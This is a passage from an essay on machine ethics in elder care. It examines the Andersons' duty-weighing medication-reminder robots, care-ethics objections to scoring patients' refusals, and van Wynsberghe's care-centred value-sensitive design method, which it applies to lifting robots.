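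For a vitamin, the overseer might enter no harm from a missed dose and some benefit, which is lost over 24 hours. The difference on benefit then never exceeds 2, and the fourth line requires 3, so the robot never reports her. If a drug is harmless to miss but greatly improves her day, and its benefit is gone after eight hours, the difference would reach 3 at 14:00.

Suppose she has thought about the stroke, prefers the risk to an afternoon of dizziness, and has made a fully autonomous decision. In MedEthEx, accepting it would score +2 on autonomy, and the difference between notifying and not notifying would be −3. The third and fourth lines both require at least −2, so the robot would never email the doctor about any drug. If the autonomy score were one point lower, it would send a report at 11:00. To report anybody, the robot has to score every refusal as less than fully autonomous or use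 a different autonomy scale from MedEthEx. It would then send the same email about a woman with a sore throat as about a woman with a settled preference.

The ethicists' verdicts also don't settle the time of the email. In MedEthEx the two actions have mirror-image scores for harm, so the difference between them is always 0, 2 or 4. The verdicts show that a difference of 2 is enough to justify another attempt and that 0 is too little by itself, but they don't show where between the two the line should fall. The learning program put it at 1. Bounds of 2 and 0.1 would also fit all 18 cases, but the doctor would hear at 14:00 with the first and before 8:30 with the second. The choice hardly matters for an adviser that uses only whole numbers, but for a robot that tracks gradually rising scores, it determines how long the woman has before someone learns that she said no. The Andersons intended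 to revise the rule whenever ethicists' verdicts on new cases required it, so asking ethicists about the in-between cases could settle where the line should fall.

### The later eldercare robot

The Andersons' *Scientific American* article imagines a day in the life of a full version of EthEl, in which reminding is one of the robot's many jobs and nobody refuses anything. The robot charges in a corner until its batteries are full. Its duty to do good then overrides its duty to maintain itself, and it goes round the room asking residents if they need anything. When a resident in distress asks for a nurse, the duty to prevent harm takes over. At ten the robot gives a man his medication. When everybody settles down to watch television and the robot's batteries run low, it returns to its corner.

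A robot like this needs more duties, and the Andersons developed a different way of finding them. *Towards a Principle-Based Healthcare Agent* describes a program that discusses particular cases with an ethicist. Through these discussions the program arrives at the ethically relevant features of each action, how many degrees each feature needs, a duty to minimise or maximise it, and a principle for choosing when the duties conflict. The Andersons also changed the principle's role. Their robot uses it to select the best action at each moment, whereas many proposals for ethical machines check whether an action is acceptable and block it if it isn't. They held that the robot's human designers, not the robot, are responsible for what it does.

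The later robot has six possible actions. It can charge its battery, remind a patient about medication, engage with a patient, warn a patient who has not complied, notify the overseer, or look for tasks. It has seven duties:

- to honour commitments
- to maintain its own readiness
- to minimise harm to the patient
- to maximise good to the patient
- to minimise the time without interaction
- to respect autonomy
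- to prevent the patient from staying immobile for too long

The robot uses its sensors and the overseer's instructions to determine, for example, that its battery is low, that a reminder is due, or that a patient has refused medication or ignored a warning. It scores every action on every duty, ranks the actions by the learned principle, and performs the highest-ranked one. It repeats this as circumstances change.

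In one situation that the Andersons worked through, reminding the patient ranks highest. It scores +1 on honouring commitments, where every other action scores −1. It scores −1 on good to the patient, where looking for tasks is the only action that scores +1. So the robot treats the reminder as a commitment that it must keep, and the drug's benefit has little effect on the choice. Reminding loses no points on autonomy, while warning the patient scores −1 and notifying the overseer scores −2.

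The last of these scores is new. MedEthEx allowed no −2 on autonomy because it reserved that score for forced treatment, but here emailing the doctor gets it. This seems a fair change, since many people would mind being reported to their doctor much more than being asked twice. It also shows how much the scores depend on what the designers choose to compare. The robot can now take more steps when the woman refuses a tablet. It reminds her, warns her if she refuses, and can notify the overseer if she ignores the warning. As with EthEl, no action on the list amounts to accepting her answer. The robot accepts it when charging its battery or looking for another task ranks higher.

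In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) report that they built the system both in simulation and in a real robot. They defend their choice of domain by arguing that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat them than on how human beings should treat each other, and that where ethicists agree, their verdicts can provide the principle. This is plausible for a robot that hands over a television remote, but harder to accept for one that must respond to a refusal, since people who disagree about when a nurse may override a patient will probably also disagree about when a robot may.

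### What the rules rested on

The only evidence behind the original rule was the verdicts of three people. Two were the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who had discussed cases of this kind in a 1989 book on deciding for other people. The third was the project's own ethicist, whose views the team described as reflecting a general consensus. The team assumed that other medical ethicists would agree with the verdicts, but did not survey them.

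From four cases, the program produced a rule that gave the right answer in the other 14. Anderson and colleagues saw this as support for their method. They were also pleased that the program had found a principle that ethicists had not spelled out and that fits Ross's view that causing harm is worse than failing to do good. But the 14 cases were not a demanding test, because they differ from the four only in the size of scores the team had already chosen, and most of the answers follow from common sense once the four are settled. For example, if a worker should try again when a patient's refusal is not fully autonomous and could lead to some harm, she should also try again when the harm would be severe. A harder test would give ethicists a full description of a refusal and check whether they chose the same scores. The paper reports neither this test nor any test with patients.

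Others thought the Andersons' model too simple for a different reason. *Moral Coppélia*, in which Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues describe a rival moral reasoner, cites Wallach, Franklin and Allen's judgment that the model is rudimentary and can't accommodate the complexity of human decision making. Michael Anderson himself says in UConn Today's *The Ethical Robot*, an article from Susan Leigh Anderson's university, that the research is in its early stages, and he and Susan Leigh Anderson wrote in *Scientific American* that the study of machine ethics was "only at its beginnings".

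### Whether any such robot reached ordinary care

No published account appears to describe a robot that weighs duties being used in ordinary care by 2026. The Andersons' robots were prototypes and demonstrations, and their 2018 paper still presents the eldercare robot as an example of a general approach to building ethical machines.

Medication reminder robots with no ethical principle programmed into them came closer to real care. In *Feasibility Study of a Robotic Medication Assistant for the Elderly*, Tiwari, Warren and colleagues (2011) had 10 fairly independent residents of an aged care facility take their medicines while a robot ran a reminder program. All 10 completed the session and most found the robot easy to use, though there were a number of technical errors. The trial tested whether people could work with the robot, and because the participants took their medicines, it offers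 little guidance on what to do when someone refuses.

Eight years later, the machine ethicist Adam Poulsen was still describing such robots as something to aim for. In Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, which the Andersons co-wrote, he argues that care robots should adapt to each patient's values, and concedes that "today's care robots are not AMAs" (artificial moral agents). *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, an undated post on Bioethics Today, similarly says that robots which schedule medication reminders and carry out safety checks for people with mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory and thinking greater than normal ageing brings, will need ethical guidance functions. This suggests that its writers didn't know of a robot in use that already had adequate ones.

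Nobody has recorded how older people respond over months to a robot that reports their refusals, or whether they start hiding their pills from it. The designers and their critics have therefore had to argue from the robot's design and from invented cases.

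## The care ethics case against weighing duties, 2010–2018

Aimee van Wynsberghe received her doctorate in July 2012 for a thesis on how to design care robots. In *Designing robots with care*, a University of Twente news item about the thesis, she uses the example of a patient who refuses medication to explain why the subject needs attention. A robot "can offer the medication again, but when?" She adds that it can't talk to the patient and convince him that he needs the drug, and she asks who is responsible if the robot makes a mistake.

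EthEl already answered "when?" with a time calculated from the overseer's entries about the drug. But the right moment to ask again might be after the woman's visitors have left, or once her throat has stopped hurting, and neither is a fact about the drug. Van Wynsberghe's remark about convincing the patient is also open to criticism, because it assumes that he is wrong to refuse. A care ethicist should first find out whether he is.

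Many critics of care robots argue in general terms. A post from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) reduces their case to two premises, that good care requires certain features and that widespread use of robots would make some of them impossible. The writer considers the second premise too vague unless critics specify which features robots block and why. Care ethicists and philosophers close to them have given at least five different answers. Most were writing about care robots in general, so applying their arguments to a robot that scores duties often requires some reconstruction.

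### Seeing what the refusal means

Before a robot can apply a rule to the woman's refusal, somebody has to interpret her "no, thank you" and turn it into scores. The first argument is that most of the moral judgment happens at this step. Its premises are that a rule applied to scores cannot correct a misreading that went into them, and that interpreting a refusal well takes moral skill as well as information. The first premise is hard to dispute, since MedEthEx cannot check the health worker's opinion of whether a refusal is fully autonomous.

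The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh offers the best support for the second premise, in a chapter of van Rysewyk and Pontier's *Machine Medical Ethics* (2015). He distinguishes knowing that something is so, which people can learn from textbooks, from knowing how to do something, which they learn by practice. Following Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, he says beginners depend on rules while experts grasp a situation intuitively. He thinks ethics is also mainly know-how, and is part of the practice instead of policing it from outside. On this view, noticing that a patient's "no" sounds odd today is part of nursing her well. Coeckelbergh accepts that machines can follow rules and learn, and that some may even reason from ethical principles. But he says they lack the intuition, emotion and judgement that people need when something out of the ordinary happens.

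Kimani's example of a medication system fits the tablet closely. The system can dispense the right drug at the right dose and still be unable to judge whether the patient is well enough for it now, or whether she seems more confused than yesterday. Kimani also mentions pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen. Their makers validated them mainly on lighter skin, and they overestimate oxygen levels in patients with darker skin, so staff can miss a dangerous decline. A robot that listens for refusals would also miss some, and the overseer would hear only about those it detected.

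Intuition is unreliable, though, because an experienced nurse can confidently misread a refusal. Neither Coeckelbergh nor Kimani compares how often nurses and machines misread refusals. Principlists also agree that people must describe a case before they weigh anything in it. So the argument leaves weighing in place but makes it a small last step. It is stronger against EthEl than against MedEthEx, because EthEl works without the health worker's reading and has nothing to replace it.

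### Finding another option

EthEl could remind the woman, notify the overseer or do neither, and the later eldercare robot ranked six actions. Human carers often respond to a refusal with something no one had listed in advance. Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Health Care, Capabilities, and AI Assistive Technologies*, says that moral imagination has a role when people face a dilemma and try to find "a new action option". He is discussing how carers should apply principles of good care and doesn't mention a robot's list of actions, but his point easily extends to one. Even if a robot chooses the best action on a fixed list, the best response may not be on that list.

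MedEthEx's scales show how much the result depends on the list of duties. Suppose the woman's throat hurts, missing the tablet risks some harm, and benefit plays no part. The third row below is an invented addition.

| Response | Harm | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Try again with the tablet | +1 | −1 |
| Accept the refusal | −1 | +1 |
| Offer to get the drug as a liquid, which she welcomes | +1 | +1 |

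With only the first two rows, the duties concerning harm and autonomy conflict, and a rule is needed to choose between them. Including the third row removes the dilemma, because that row is at least as good as the others on both duties and nobody has to weigh one against the other.

The Andersons can fairly reply that notifying the overseer is on the list, and that a doctor who gets the email can ring the pharmacist, so the robot can draw on a human being's imagination to some extent. It would help if the email included her reason for refusing. A designer could also add liquid medicine to the list, or build a robot that finds out about the sore throat by talking to her. Van Wynsberghe's remark that a robot can't talk to the patient is now dated. Kimani cites research in which patients rated AI-written responses as highly empathetic, although their trust fell when they learned that a machine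 had written them. But a robot with fifty options would still have to choose between them, so this argument is an objection to short lists and offers little guidance on how a robot should choose from a long one.

### Who brings the tablet

Care ethicists also hold that the worth of an act depends on who does it and on the history between the two people. Coeckelbergh's chapter partly makes this case with two comparisons. Someone who cooks for a friend shows care in the cooking itself, even with a microwave, but cooking that has become routine is only a service. Flowers that a lover gives without thinking lose their point in the same way. He concludes that good care lies in how people do things, and he welcomes machines that help them act in a more caring way.

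His comparisons are about manner, while the claim about history comes more from van Wynsberghe. Liedo and colleagues describe her idea of care as a practice that develops over time and is shaped by the relationships between the people in it. *Care Centered Value Sensitive Design*, a set of slides about her approach on the site of KIVI, the Dutch engineers' institute, gives a practical reason why this matters, which is that patients need trust to be honest about their symptoms and take their medication.

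Suppose the woman hears "it's time for your tablet" from a daughter who sat with her through a month in hospital, and the next day hears the same words, about the same drug, from a machine that arrived on Monday. The duty scores are assigned to an action, such as reminding, and don't account for who is doing the reminding or how the last refusal went.

In 2011 Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, argued that philosophers had looked at what care robots might do to patients and had neglected what carers gain by caring. She thought that caring has moral goods of its own, which a carer may lose by handing the work over, but also that a robot might help a carer to keep going. Kimani credits Vallor with going furthest in asking how technology shapes the character and practical wisdom of carers. In the woman's case, a daughter who hears her mother's refusals over several years can learn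 to tell a stubborn one from a frightened one. If the robot handles the refusals and emails the doctor, the daughter has fewer chances to learn this, and none of the Andersons' seven duties concerns her. Van Wynsberghe (2016), in *Service robots, care ethics, and design*, likewise wants people to judge a robot partly by whether it helps or hinders someone in becoming a good carer.

This argument is easy to overstate. Agency nurses look after strangers every day, and many do it well. Coeckelbergh says that nobody can ask health workers to love their patients as they love their friends. In his 2009 paper he also suggested that machines could take over routine tasks and leave staff more time for personal contact. He thought that being treated like a thing was arguably less degrading when a machine did it than when a human did.

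### Autonomy as a score

MedEthEx always scores another attempt at −1 on autonomy, whether a nurse asks what worries the woman and explains what the drug does, or sighs and holds out the cup until she gives in. The first approach could leave her better able to make up her own mind next time.

The relational view of autonomy implies an objection to the Andersons' numbers, though no care ethicist seems to have stated it explicitly. Anyone who weighs autonomy against harm needs to know how much autonomy is at stake before choosing a response. If the way of responding changes that amount, no one can set the score in advance. A fixed score also makes the two duties seem to conflict when one good conversation might serve both.

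Others worry about refused medication but don't base their concern on a relational theory. TU Eindhoven's *The dilemmas of a care robot in the home* includes a warning that a robot's response to a refusal could reduce older people's autonomy and lead in the extreme to "quite authoritarian robots". The objection is that the robot gives autonomy too little weight, which a designer could answer by changing the scores.

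Coeckelbergh (2015), in *Artificial agents, good care, and modernity*, lists ten working criteria of good care, one of which is that patients accept some vulnerability and dependence on others. He thinks many people are so attached to independence that they would choose a machine's care over a person's. They would then depend totally on the machine while denying the social side of their lives. This concern applies to a woman who likes the robot because it saves her from asking her daughter for help. A carer might also misuse the criterion by telling a woman who refuses a tablet that she ought to accept her dependence. Coeckelbergh doesn't apply the criterion to refusals, and another of his criteria requires good care to stay within the limits set by respect for autonomy and the other principles.

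A builder can meet much of the relational objection. She can list explaining and nagging as separate actions and score them differently, or count the effect of each on the woman's confidence over the next few months. The relational view also fails to resolve some conflicts. A woman who has had every explanation and all the support she could want may still refuse a drug that prevents strokes, and the nurse must then either press her or leave her alone. Van Wynsberghe accepts this. She says that care ethics starts from relationships, roles and responsibilities but gives no equation for solving a dilemma, and that from this starting point both consequences and duties "must be weighed".

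### Answering for what happens

In his 2015 article, Coeckelbergh argues that a machine cannot take up the role and responsibility of a carer. As long as people see the machine as a tool, its human user keeps both. Once it appears to have taken over the caring, people expect concern that it can't give. He therefore rejects machines in care when they appear to be agents taking over care tasks. He also opposes Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's proposal to make artificial agents more ethical, and would rather find machines a better role. He assumes that machines have no emotions and can't really be concerned about anyone, and says that philosophers who disagree have the burden of proof.

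Because he judges robots by how they appear, his verdict on the woman's robot depends on how she sees it. He could accept it if she regards it as a talking clock that her doctor has set, but not if she regards it as the nurse who now visits her, even though the program is the same.

Kimani distinguishes responsibility from being moved. With a care robot, she says, responsibility spreads over designers, clinicians and institutions until no one in particular is concerned with a given person's need. When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the nearest human, who is in what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Suppose the robot emails the doctor at eleven about the missed tablet, the doctor is with patients until four, and the woman has a stroke at two. The engineers built what they had promised and the robot followed its rule, so the doctor will probably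 have to explain himself. A human carer can also be moved by a patient's distress and may treat her differently because of it. Kimani says that a robot can register the distress and produce a soothing reply but cannot be moved by it.

Some of this applies to human care as well. The Andersons at least name someone responsible, the designers, and it can also be hard to tell who is to blame within the organisation that employs a visiting nurse. Coeckelbergh himself had weakened the point about feeling in 2009, when he observed that mass care seldom leaves staff time for deep feeling and that professionals are often expected to keep some distance. Critics who required deep feeling would have to reject much of the care that people already give each other. He also imagined a "Care Experience Machine", modelled on a thought experiment by Robert Nozick, that would give patients the experience of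 all the care they need without any human involvement. He shares the common reluctance to plug patients into it, but he finds it unclear exactly why that would be wrong.

Van Wynsberghe's position is less clear. The abstract of her thesis, *Designing robots with care* (2012), says that a care practice looks better with a human present, but that the human may not live up to the ideal. In 2016 she made reciprocity a condition of any care practice. Yet one of her examples is a cow that walks up to a milking robot for relief and gets it. If that is enough, a robot can be a reciprocal partner without being moved by anything. She also allows that more capable machines could become such partners for people. In 2018 she co-wrote a paper against building artificial moral agents at all, and machine ethicists replied to it.

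### Two refusals with the same scores

A direct way to test the case against weighing is to look for two refusals that the scores can't tell apart. Ada and Beth are invented. Each takes a daily tablet to prevent strokes, and missing a dose risks some harm. Ada says no because she believes she took it at breakfast, but her pill box shows that she didn't. Beth says no because a neighbour reacted badly to the same drug, and her hands are shaking. Neither refusal is fully autonomous on the principlist account, since Ada is misinformed and Beth is acting from an irrational fear. On MedEthEx's scales, both cases look like this:

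| Response | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again now | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Accept for now | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Difference | +2 | 0 | −2 |

These differences satisfy the third line of the Andersons' published rule, so the advice is to try again in both cases. Trying again is right for Ada, who only needs to see the pill box. But Beth would become more frightened if a machine asked her again, and it would be better to leave her until the nurse can sit with her at lunchtime.

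Changing the rule can't help. If Ada and Beth have the same scores, any non-random rule that chooses an action from the scores alone will choose the same action for both, whether it is a weighted sum, a list of thresholds or a huge neural network. If the two women need different actions, at least one gets the wrong one. More training doesn't help either. An ethicist's verdict on Ada makes (+2, 0, −2) a positive example for the learning program, and her verdict on Beth makes the same scores a negative example, so no rule can fit both.

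A machine ethicist will reply that the pair shows only that a feature is missing, and that the builder should add a column for distress because Beth's distress matters. This is a good reply, and it fits the Andersons' later method of finding relevant features through cases. Contradictory verdicts would even help the builder find the missing feature. If trying again scores 0 on distress for Ada and −2 for Beth, and accepting scores 0 for both, the differences become (+2, 0, −2, 0) and (+2, 0, −2, −2). The builder can then add to the third line a requirement that the difference on distress be at least −1, and the rule no longer favours pressing Beth. A careful scorer might get much the same result by counting Beth's fear as a harm.

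Cora is as frightened as Beth and has the same four scores, but last spring she told her nurse that tablets scare her and asked the nurse to keep trying whenever she panicked. The nurse should probably try again. The builder can add a column for earlier requests, but Cora made her request to a nurse she trusted, and it is far from clear that it covers a machine. So the builder also needs a column for who is asking the patient.

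The number of possible cases multiplies with each factor added. MedEthEx had 18 cases. Adding three grades of distress would make 54, adding whether there was an earlier request would make 108, and adding three kinds of asker would make 324.

### Whether the list of features ends

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy gave a general reason to think that a builder who works like this will never finish. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), he argues that a consideration that is a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason on the other side. This contradicts Ross's view that a prima facie duty always counts in the same direction, even when other duties outweigh it. In one of Dancy's examples, borrowing a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to the friend, but not if the friend stole it from the library. Dancy was writing about moral reasons in general and is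 not a care ethicist, though Noddings had similar doubts about how alike two encounters can be.

Likewise, the woman's third refusal in one morning could be a reason to stop asking if she has explained each time that she prefers the risk to the dizziness, but a reason to send for somebody if she had refused nothing in the previous two years.

The Andersons' original rule can't represent a feature that switches sides like this. Each line sets minimum differences in score, so improving an action's score on any duty can never turn the verdict against that action. If features can switch sides, the verdict on one combination of scores is a poor guide to the verdict on another, and an ethicist might have to judge a large share of the 324 combinations. A builder could write conditions into the rule for when a feature switches, but Dancy would expect those conditions to have exceptions too.

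If two cases call for different answers, they must differ in some respect, and a builder can always add a column for that difference. Dancy can accept this, but his claim implies that nobody can list all such differences in advance. A list that grew with every awkward case would gradually become a record of past cases, whereas the Andersons wanted a general principle for unforeseen situations.

Dancy's critics have a strong answer. They say the reason for returning the book was that things should go back to their rightful owners, not simply that someone had borrowed it from a friend, and that reason holds in both cases. Similarly, the number of refusals is only evidence of how settled or how ill the woman is. Respect for a settled choice and protection for a sick person count the same way every time. If this is right, the list of duties can be short and fixed, while the list of facts that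 affect the scores, such as Beth's shaking hands and Cora's conversation last spring, has no obvious end. Van Wynsberghe stresses that needs belong to a particular person and can change from one minute to the next, so these facts can change too, and a score that was right at eight may be wrong by noon.

A robot might do some good without a complete list, which no nurse has either. It could handle the common refusals and pass the unusual ones to a person, but it would have to recognise which ones are unusual. Beth's scores were exactly the same as Ada's, so the robot could not use them to tell the two cases apart.

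### What each argument would rule out

A robot that found out why the woman was refusing, and could come up with more ways to respond, would largely meet the first two arguments, about missed meanings and short lists of options. Both arguments are about limited inputs, if the list of options counts as an input. Most of what Ada, Beth and Cora show is also about inputs.

A robot could meet part of the argument about who brings the tablet by keeping a record of earlier refusals, but it still wouldn't be the daughter. That objection, like the argument that a machine can't take responsibility or be emotionally moved, applies to any machine, including a talking alarm clock that weighs no duties and a robot programmed with Tronto's four elements. Anyone convinced by these objections has a reason to want a human being in the room, but no particular reason to object to duty scores.

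That leaves two objections to weighing itself, and neither is decisive. The relational objection applies when the response changes how much autonomy the woman has, but not when a well-supported woman says no. Dancy's objection, if his critics are wrong, applies to any rule in which duties always count the same way. The care theorists who wrote most about robots did not reject principles. Van Wynsberghe expects people to weigh duties eventually, and Coeckelbergh says that principles rule out some unacceptable practices but give "only limited guidance" on what good care is. The stronger complaint is that a duty-weighing robot starts weighing too early and with too little information.

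Human carers can do the same. Coeckelbergh argues that modern health care divides the work into such small pieces that care workers come to resemble machines even before they work alongside robots. A nurse who offers the tablet at eight, ticks "declined" and hurries to the next room has as little information about the woman's reasons as EthEl has.

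## Care-centred value-sensitive design as the alternative, 2012–2026

In *Designing Robots for Care*, van Wynsberghe (2012) proposed another way to fix a robot that weighs principles too early, besides giving it better information. She wanted ethicists and engineers to study how people already do a piece of care work and then work out how a robot would change it. Her method, care-centred value-sensitive design (CCVSD), concerns the ethics of the people who design, use and regulate robots. She leaves the question of how a robot might reason about right and wrong to machine ethicists.

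### Values as design requirements

The method builds on value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn developed for computer systems in the 1990s. They held that using a technology promotes some values and damages others, so designers should consider values from the beginning. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe describe values as non-functional requirements, an engineering term for qualities a system must have besides performing its function.

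Kozlovski (2022), in *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design*, describes three kinds of investigation, which designers repeat as they learn more. In the conceptual investigation, they identify whom the technology will affect and analyse the values at stake. In the empirical one, they interview people, run surveys and test prototypes. In the technical one, they study what existing machines can do and which features promote which values. For a hospital's record system, the values might include both patients' confidentiality and doctors' need to open files quickly.

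Manders-Huits objected in 2011 that the values in this procedure have no normative foundation. Designers can find that a care home's managers prefer short visits and its residents prefer long ones, but the procedure gives them no grounds for choosing between them. Van Wynsberghe takes that foundation from care ethics and uses Tronto's four moral elements as the values. She accepts that designers could in principle use another moral theory.

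In *Understanding the complexity of care in context*, her slides on the Dutch engineers' site, van Wynsberghe starts from a longer list that includes patient safety from the World Health Organization, compassion from a nursing home's mission statement, and human touch from care ethicists. She argues that all of them fall under the four elements or correspond to them. That is a bold claim, since it is hard to see which element covers a fair division of staff time between residents.

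She also changes the fourth element. According to *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), she departs from Tronto by assigning reciprocity to the person who receives care, while the other three elements belong to the carer. This affects how each account treats a refusal. On Tronto's version, the nurse should heed the man's pushing, but van Wynsberghe's also counts it as his contribution to the care, so a robot that made it impossible or useless would damage the practice even if it lifted him perfectly.

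### Five components and six steps

A team that follows the method describes a piece of care work under five headings:

- context, such as a hospital ward, a nursing home or a private home
- practice, such as lifting, bathing, feeding or delivering sheets
- actors, meaning everyone and everything involved
- type of robot, which may assist a carer, enable her to do more, or replace her
- manifestation of the moral elements, meaning how attentiveness, responsibility, competence and reciprocity appear in what people do

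The last heading is the least obvious, and van Wynsberghe's slides illustrate it with a bath. The carer draws a curtain for privacy and chats, which prepares the patient and builds trust. She shows competence through the water temperature, the force she uses and how she positions the patient. A designer who wrote down only "wash patient" would miss most of this, and might build a machine that washes people well but leaves them less willing to be honest with the next nurse.

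Van Wynsberghe set out six steps in 2016:

1. The team visits the place, reads the relevant research, and describes the practice as it is before the robot.
2. It describes how the care values appear in that practice, and who has which role and responsibility.
3. It describes the robot's appearance and capabilities, including how much human input it needs.
4. It describes the same practice again with the robot in it, preferably after watching the robot at work.
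5. It compares the two descriptions for changes in roles and responsibilities, in relationships between people, in dealings between people and the robot, and in the care values.
6. It makes recommendations for design, redesign, use or policy.

The team can apply these steps to an existing robot or to one that has not been built. Van Wynsberghe's 2013 paper, *A method for integrating ethics into the design of robots*, applies them to an unbuilt healthcare robot. With no prototype to examine, the team uses step 3 to work out what the robot should be able to do, based on the first two steps. Early in development, the team can change the whole interface or decide how much the robot does by itself, but later it can make only small changes to the hardware or software. Van Wynsberghe expects teams to repeat steps 3 to 6.

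### The lift, step by step

Her slides apply the method to lifting in a nursing home, and the case fits the six steps.

The staff already use a mechanical lift, so the description in step 1 includes a machine. The actors are the nurse, the resident, the bed, the lift, the curtain and the room, among others. The nurse uses a remote control to raise the resident and lower him into a chair. She doesn't touch him while he is in the air, and they don't make eye contact because he hangs too high and she is watching the remote.

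In step 2, van Wynsberghe asks whether the nurse is attending to the patient or to the machine. The nurse and the lift share responsibility, and the patient trusts the lift because he trusts the nurse and the institution. The lift is competent in its angle, speed and timing but has no social competence. Reciprocity depends on the nurse, who can tell whether and when the patient has been lifted, because the lift can't perceive this alone.

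Step 3 introduces two robots. RI-MAN, from the Riken Institute in Japan, lifts people autonomously and replaces the carer. HAL (Hybrid Assistive Limb), made by Cyberdyne, is a powered exoskeleton that the nurse wears and that takes some of the weight.

In step 4 the team imagines or watches each robot at work. With RI-MAN, the home hands all four elements to the robot. The resident loses touch, eye contact and conversation, and he learns to trust the robot, but it is unclear whether he will later trust a human carer. With HAL, the nurse and the resident share attentiveness and reciprocity, while the nurse and the suit share competence and responsibility.

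The comparison in step 5 depends heavily on step 2, where van Wynsberghe insists that the team describe existing practice as it really is. Here that practice is poor. Compared with a nurse lifting by hand, RI-MAN takes away touch and eye contact. The mechanical lift had already removed those, so replacing it with RI-MAN takes away much less, mainly the nurse's presence in the room. HAL restores some of what the mechanical lift removed.

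For step 6, van Wynsberghe judges HAL ethically sound for hospitals and nursing homes because carers there need to establish trust and have needs of their own. She leaves room for RI-MAN in private homes, perhaps because someone at home often has no nurse in the building and, without the robot, would stay in bed until somebody came. Her analysis is theoretical, and she doesn't report asking residents what they thought of either robot.

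### Adding a refusal

Van Wynsberghe's worked case does not include a refusal, so the discussion below extends it to the man with advanced dementia, who stiffens and pushes when the lift begins.

| Arrangement | Who notices | Who can stop the lift | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical lift | The nurse, if she looks up from the remote | The nurse | The nurse, and the home that chose the lift |
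| RI-MAN alone with him | The sensors, if the engineers provided for this | The robot, by a rule its engineers wrote | The engineers and the home, but nobody in the room |
| HAL | The nurse, who has her arms around him | The nurse | The nurse, and the makers if the suit fails to follow her |

HAL does best here too, but because the suit carries part of the load, the nurse may not feel how hard he is pushing. A team would have to test that with a nurse wearing it.

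Stopping a lift partway needs more thought than the table suggests, because a man hanging between bed and chair is worse off than he was in either. Someone has to talk to him while deciding whether to lower him back or carry on. A robot could follow a fixed rule and lower him. Engineers could give him a stop button, but a man who doesn't understand what the robot's arms are for is unlikely to use it.

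The method also may not cover him at all. In 2016 van Wynsberghe said that a team should use CCVSD only for a robot that joins a care practice, and that the person receiving care takes part in such a practice with intention. An infant who stops crying after a feed and a person in a coma both deserve care, she says, but can't reciprocate in this way. If the man's stiffening is a mere reaction, like the infant's, the method doesn't officially apply to the refusal that is hardest to interpret. Her example of a cow at a milking robot implies a much lower standard, which a man who pushes an arm off his own body surely meets. She doesn't discuss dementia here, so a team working in a care home would first need to settle whether the method applies.

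### From choosing an action to arranging a practice

A machine ethicist working on RI-MAN would list its possible actions, such as carrying on, lowering the man or calling a nurse, and look for a principle to choose among them. A team following CCVSD would ask whether anyone should leave him alone with the machine. It would also ask which carer he knows, whether the lift has to happen at that hour, and who has time to come back if he refuses. The daughter in Backhouse and colleagues' interviews had dealt with a refusal in this way. She got her mother ready for bed before the evening nap and had little resistance left to override.

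For the tablet, the team would begin with how the woman takes her medicine now. Suppose her daughter rings at breakfast, a nurse comes on Tuesdays, and the woman tends to skip the tablet on days when she expects visitors. Before the robot arrives, her daughter hears her refuse and usually finds out why. With EthEl, she gives her refusal to a machine, and the doctor reads about it three hours later. After comparing the two, the team might recommend that the robot ring the daughter, if the woman agrees, or that the doctor move the dose to the evening. Or it might conclude that she doesn't need a robot.

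The Andersons' question still arises when the daughter doesn't pick up and the robot must either email somebody or leave the matter alone. The design team will have settled this beforehand, so the robot is what Moor calls an implicit ethical agent, with the moral decision built into it. Deciding in advance lets the woman take part and say whether she wants anyone told, which EthEl's five entries never allowed. But when the team meets, nobody can know why she will refuse on a particular morning, and EthEl had no information about her reasons either.

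### When the values conflict

The HAL suit makes choosing a lifting aid look easier than it is, because it both spares the nurse's back and keeps her in contact with the resident. Many choices will lack an option like that. A home might have to choose between a machine that protects its staff's backs very well but leaves residents with little human contact, and a suit that protects backs less well but keeps the contact. The team can use the four elements to describe this difference, but not to decide between the two.

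Kozlovski makes this objection in general terms. He reads van Wynsberghe as assuming that a moral framework and close attention to context will resolve any conflict. He thinks this fails when values are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures both. His example is a choice between two nuclear reactors, one scoring 8 on security and 4 on sustainability, the other 3 and 9. Without an exchange rate between the two values, nobody can add the scores up. It may be that neither reactor is better and that they aren't equally good either, a relation philosophers call parity.

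Kozlovski allows that a side constraint sometimes settles the matter. If a security score of 3 is unacceptable, for example, the first reactor is chosen. A care home could similarly forbid any lift that leaves a resident with nobody to notice if he resists. That would rule out leaving RI-MAN alone with the man, and the home wouldn't have to rank contact against protecting carers' backs.

Kozlovski also examines two ways of handling conflicts that could supplement van Wynsberghe's steps. Miller and colleagues recommend surveying the people affected to find "value dams", features that even a few of them strongly oppose. If three residents in forty can't bear a machine's arms around them, the team would treat the arms as a dam, even though a majority vote would have approved them. Van de Poel recommends trying early in a project to invent an option that removes the conflict, as offering the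 tablet as a liquid does. Kozlovski finds merit in both but thinks that they too fail when values are incommensurable.

Another solution is to rank one value above all others. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* describes a framework by Sorell and Draper that does this with autonomy, for robots that keep older people company at home. Under that ranking, the woman's robot would have a clear default of reporting nothing against her wishes. The ranking would help far less with the man, and Sorell and Draper made it for people living independently.

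The objection is fair, and van Wynsberghe partly invites it when she says that care ethics provides no equation. But if she ranked the four elements, a team could apply the ranking mechanically, and care ethicists could then criticise her method much as they criticise the Andersons' scores. Several authors have since tried to add principles to CCVSD.

### Who calms the resident afterwards

Liedo and colleagues object that the method neglects how robots affect paid care workers. They use the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's term "emotional labour" for work that requires employees to manage their own and other people's feelings. Hochschild wrote mainly about flight attendants. Liedo and colleagues think care work is harder to judge, because managing feelings is part of good care and workers' satisfaction can hide exploitation, as with the home aide they quote.

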